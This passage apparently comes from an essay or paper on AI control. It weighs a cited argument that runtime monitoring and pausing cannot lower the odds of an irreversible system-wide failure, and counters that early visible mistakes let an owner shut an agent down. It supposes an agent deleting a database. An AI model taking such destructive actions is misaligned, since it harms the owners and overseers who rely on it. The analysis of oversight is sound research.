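A pause rule also works only if smaller losses come before the ruinous one, because it can't prevent a single failure from exhausting the reserve. Nagaraj and Lee argue that monitoring and intervention while the agents are running can't change the probability that an irreversible, system-wide event eventually happens. Their result assumes that these controls can't affect the rate at which such events occur. That is reasonable for a disaster that gives no warning and strikes before anyone can intervene.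 It is too pessimistic when an agent makes smaller, visible mistakes first, because the owner can switch the agent off before it deletes the database.
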